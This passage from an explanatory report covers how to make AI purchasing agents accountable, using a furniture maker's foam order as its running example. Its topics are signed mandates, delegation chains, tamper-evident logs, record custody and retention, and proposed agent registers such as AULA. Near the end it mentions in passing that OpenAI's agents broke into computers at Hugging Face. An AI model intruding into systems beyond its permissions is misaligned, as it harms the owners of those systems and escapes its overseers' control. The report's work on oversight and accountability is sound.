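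*Agent Authenticator* (2026) and *AGENTCAP* (2026) propose ways to use signatures for agents. Suppose the furniture maker lets its agent place small orders directly, with help from a sub-agent. A combination of the two designs might work like this:

1. Secure hardware on the agent's computer creates a pair of keys for one foam supplier's portal and sends the portal evidence that the private key is stored there.
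2. The purchasing manager reads a mandate in plain language on her phone. It allows the agent to buy certified foam from this supplier, for up to 2,000 euros an order, until Friday. She signs it with a passkey, a login key kept on her device, and the portal links the agent's key to the maker's account.
3. The agent can now send the portal an order, signed with its own key, together with the mandate.
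4. For a small repeat order, the agent signs a second mandate for the sub-agent. It covers the same foam and supplier, but only up to 800 euros and only until tonight.
5. The sub-agent signs its order and sends it with both mandates. The portal works back from the second mandate to the manager's signature. It checks that each signature is genuine, that the second mandate is no wider than the first, that nobody has revoked either, and that the order fits within both.

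Under *AGENTCAP*, the recipient repeats these checks every time, so if the manager revokes her mandate on Wednesday morning, the sub-agent's next order fails too.

The central rule in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) is that each later grant of authority in a chain can contain only permissions already in the grant before it. The formula is scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ), where DGᵢ is one grant and DGᵢ₊₁ is the next.

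The rule, like a limit on each payment, does not cap the total, so several sub-agents could together spend more than the manager allowed. To prevent this, *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that the system reserve part of the overall limit before it issues a single-use credential for each transaction.

### What the signatures prove

A valid chain is strong evidence that someone with the manager's passkey approved a particular text, and that the agent and sub-agent used their keys under it. This helps with attribution and also affects what the supplier can claim to have believed. In the original dispute, the supplier had never seen the instruction about certificates. A supplier that receives a mandate for certified foam but accepts an order for uncertified foam can hardly claim it thought the order was authorised.

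A careless mandate has the opposite effect. If the manager had signed a mandate for "upholstery materials up to 50,000 euros", every signature on the 48,000-euro order would be valid, and the maker would find it harder to escape the contract than if there were no mandate.

A signature cannot prove that the purchase was wise, that the manager wanted this foam, or even that she read the mandate, since people readily approve requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying permissions to a person's declared intention. This would bring the mandate closer to what she wanted, but only as far as she put it into words.

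A thief who steals a sub-agent's key can produce valid signatures, and *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) examines what the thief could do with them. If only the sub-agent's side signs the delegation record, the thief can falsely record that the furniture maker delegated the task. This false entry fails if both sides have to sign, because it lacks the maker's signature.

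*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. If the purchasing agent passed its task through another company's agent that could not sign, the portal could no longer trace the order to the manager.

### A minimum record for the foam order

Mandates record permission, and a log has to record what happened. For the original foam order, an investigator would need at least the following:

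| Record | What it should contain for the foam order |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The sentence about certified foam, who wrote it and when, and the full text the model received just before the order |
| Authority | The mandate or account settings in force, their limits and expiry, and any revocation |
| Versions | The exact model, orchestration software, built-in instructions and settings |
| Memory | The notes the software retrieved, and any summary that replaced earlier text |
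| Tool calls and results | The search results, the order, the supplier's confirmation and the bank's response |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what the screen displayed, or the setting that made approval unnecessary |
| Sub-agent messages | The order as the purchasing agent sent it and as the sub-agent received it |

The full text in the first row matters most because only it can show whether an instruction was lost or ignored. If the instruction was lost, the memory and sub-agent records help show where.

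The maker does not need this much detail for all 10,800 actions. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could record only actions above a certain significance. That works if the software identifies significant actions before taking them, for example by treating every order and payment as significant. The software must also save the earlier steps that an order relied on, such as the summary that omitted the instruction.

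### Making tampering visible

A dispute may start months after the order, when the company that holds the log already knows which entries would hurt it. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing the text changes the code. The software computes the code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code and H is the hash function. If the agent builder deletes entry 6,200, the codes from that point on no longer match the entries.

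The builder could recompute all the later codes and present a consistent but false log. To prevent this, its software can send the latest code to the furniture maker every hour. The maker learns nothing about the log's contents, but can prove it if the builder later rewrites older entries.

A hash chain does not ensure that the log is true or complete, because the software could write a false entry or fail to record a step. The builder could also delete the entire log, though the maker's codes would prove that one had existed. An investigator should therefore compare the log with the bank's and supplier's records.

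### Who should hold the record

In the foam case, every company holds something that could help another company sue it.

| Company | Records it controls | What they might reveal against it |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | Instructions, permissions, approvals | It let the agent pay without approval |
| Agent builder | Orchestration logs, memory, software versions | Its software dropped the instruction |
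| Model developer | Model inputs and outputs, model versions | The model received the instruction and ignored it |
| Sub-agent's supplier | Incoming messages, order forms | Its software discarded the certificate requirement |

Giving the whole record to one of these companies would let it control the evidence against itself. It seems better for each company to keep its own part, and for both companies in every handover to keep a copy of the message. An independent custodian could hold the hash codes and an encrypted copy of the order and payment records, and release a record only by court order or under a procedure the companies have agreed on. Because the custodian would cost money and attract hackers, this arrangement is better suited to companies whose agents make large payments than to those whose agents make small purchases, such as stationery.

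Some companies will prefer to have no record. Courts can draw conclusions from missing evidence, but only after a dispute has started. *Agent Authenticator* offers an earlier sanction, because a break in the chain of action records revokes the agent's credential. If a builder switched off logging, its agent could no longer place orders. The maker's contract could add that if the builder cannot produce an agreed record, the builder must prove that its software did not lose the instruction.

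### How long to keep it

In 2024, Chan and colleagues reported that some companies offered business customers access to language models without logging. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. If the agent's supplier had kept logs for only that long, the records of the first 18 days of its three-week run would have been gone by the end, perhaps including the record of when the instruction was lost.

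The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not apply, because the purchasing agent is not a high-risk system. Claimants in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, and claims under the EU's product liability rules generally expire ten years after the product went on the market. Chan and colleagues also point out that harm may appear after an agent no longer exists, so its logs may have to be kept beyond that point.

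*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* recommends different retention rules for routine data and for evidence. The furniture maker might delete ordinary price searches after six months, keep order and payment records for six years, and records of the materials in its chairs for ten. It should suspend deletion of anything relevant as soon as it expects a claim.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The cost of storage is a poor reason for keeping no log of a text-based agent. If each of the 10,800 actions sends the model 400,000 characters, or about 0.4 megabytes, the whole run comes to about 4.3 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that costs roughly one euro a year. Protecting and searching the log cost far more.

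Privacy is a better reason to limit logging. An agent with access to the manager's email will log messages from colleagues and customers who never dealt with it, and a detailed log of the agent's work is nearly a log of her own work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* proposes a useful test, which is whether courts, regulators and affected people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The burned customer's lawyer needs to see the foam order and the messages that led to it, but not the manager's medical appointments.

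A hash chain can also let the custodian reveal one entry, withhold the others and still prove that the revealed entry belongs to the original log, provided that each link uses the hash of an entry in place of the entry itself. The software should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as a name, and check the guess against the hash. Hashing does not necessarily take personal data outside the GDPR, so duties to erase data may still apply.

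The builder may object that the agent's built-in instructions are trade secrets. A court can usually address this by restricting who sees them, for example to independent experts. If the builder deposited a hash of the instructions before the dispute, the experts could confirm that they are reading the version the agent used.

### What companies and standards bodies have adopted

Payment and technology companies have turned some of these ideas into protocols. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which represents a user's authorisation as signed mandates tied to the transaction's contents and returns receipts. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for agents at checkout, and Visa has one that authenticates agents to merchants. Microsoft's technical specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, covers linking agents to human sponsors, chains of delegation and an identity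 registry. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, adds controls on agents' identity and authority and optional hardware monitoring (reported in Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

These efforts had not produced a common standard by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026). *AIP* (2026) lists four drafts submitted early that year to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and says each covers only part of the problem. It also criticises OAuth, the usual way to let one application use an account on another, because its tokens do not record a chain of delegation.

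NIST's work is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to trace those actions to a human's authorisation. It drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In November, it was still planning its project to demonstrate agent identity in practice.

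The project will begin with agents that companies use internally, where they have more control. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources for now, so a foam supplier that receives an order from an unknown customer's agent would get little help from the first results. Banks face the same difficulty, and some have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who attributes this to a lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised and deciding who is liable.

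### Public registers and private identifiers

A private identifier works between companies that trust its issuer, but it is less useful to a stranger, such as the fabric wholesaler whose website the purchasing agent overloaded. If the agent's requests carried only a number issued by its builder, the wholesaler would have to persuade the builder to identify its customer.

In 2025, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh raised the possibility of registering agents publicly. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Hadfield's earlier warning about agents joining the economy with "essentially zero legal infrastructure in place". A public register would give the wholesaler one place to look up the agent, and would still exist if the builder became insolvent.

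Private identifiers have practical advantages over a public register. A company can issue or withdraw one in seconds without disclosing its operations. Competitors could learn from a public register how many purchasing agents the furniture maker runs. The registrar would also have to decide whether a sub-agent that exists for two minutes needs its own entry, which brings back the problem of counting agents.

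Chaffer and colleagues worry that an agent could keep its money and abilities while dropping the identity tied to its debts and bad reputation. They propose non-transferable identities, which would stop a dishonest operator from buying a well-regarded agent's identity. The operator could still abandon a bad identity and start again with a copy of the software. To prevent that, the register has to identify the person or company behind the agent and link the new entry to the old one.

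A public register does not have to publish names. In Britain, anyone can read a car's number plate, but the vehicle register discloses the keeper's details to private parties only if they have a good reason. A similar register for agents would let the wholesaler report an agent's number and, with good reason, obtain a name. It would not help the burned customer, who already knows who made the chair.

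### Registering agents that create other agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* develops this kind of register into a proposal called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026. The public could search AULA's register by agent but not by name. The registrar would know the identity of the legal person behind every entry and disclose it as local law provides.

AULA also links each registered agent to legal documents that people and software can read. Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock compares the action with those documents. It can allow the action, refuse it, or refer it to a responsible person or to a central system with more information. In the paper's example, an agent tries to buy data for 12,000 Australian dollars with a credential that covers purchases up to 50,000. The recipient's software makes eight checks, including whether the agent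 is registered, whether anyone has revoked its authority and whether the purchase is within its limits, and then approves the transaction.

The proposal uses "replicant" for any agent created by another agent, whether it is a copy or a sub-agent with a different job. A registered replicant gets its own entry under its parent's, and its credential cannot grant permissions that the parent lacks. Revoking the parent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it. AULA records when the authority legally ended and when the software stopped. A court could use the two times to identify orders that an agent placed in between, though the supplier might still be able to enforce them if it had no reason to know that the authority had ended.

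An unregistered replicant would have no credential that participating businesses accept, but it could still break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on how many participants register, and it leaves to later work how the ceiling on replicants' permissions would function.

AULA remains a design. Simulations comparing it with existing controls were still running when the paper appeared, so there is no published evidence yet that it reduces harm. The paper discloses that two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed provisional patent applications covering the architecture. They could profit if governments made something like it compulsory. The paper argues that companies building agents should not own the legal infrastructure that governs them, because of the conflict of interest. A government considering AULA should ask whether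 the patents create a similar conflict, even though the proposal includes open protocols for the register and for checks between organisations.
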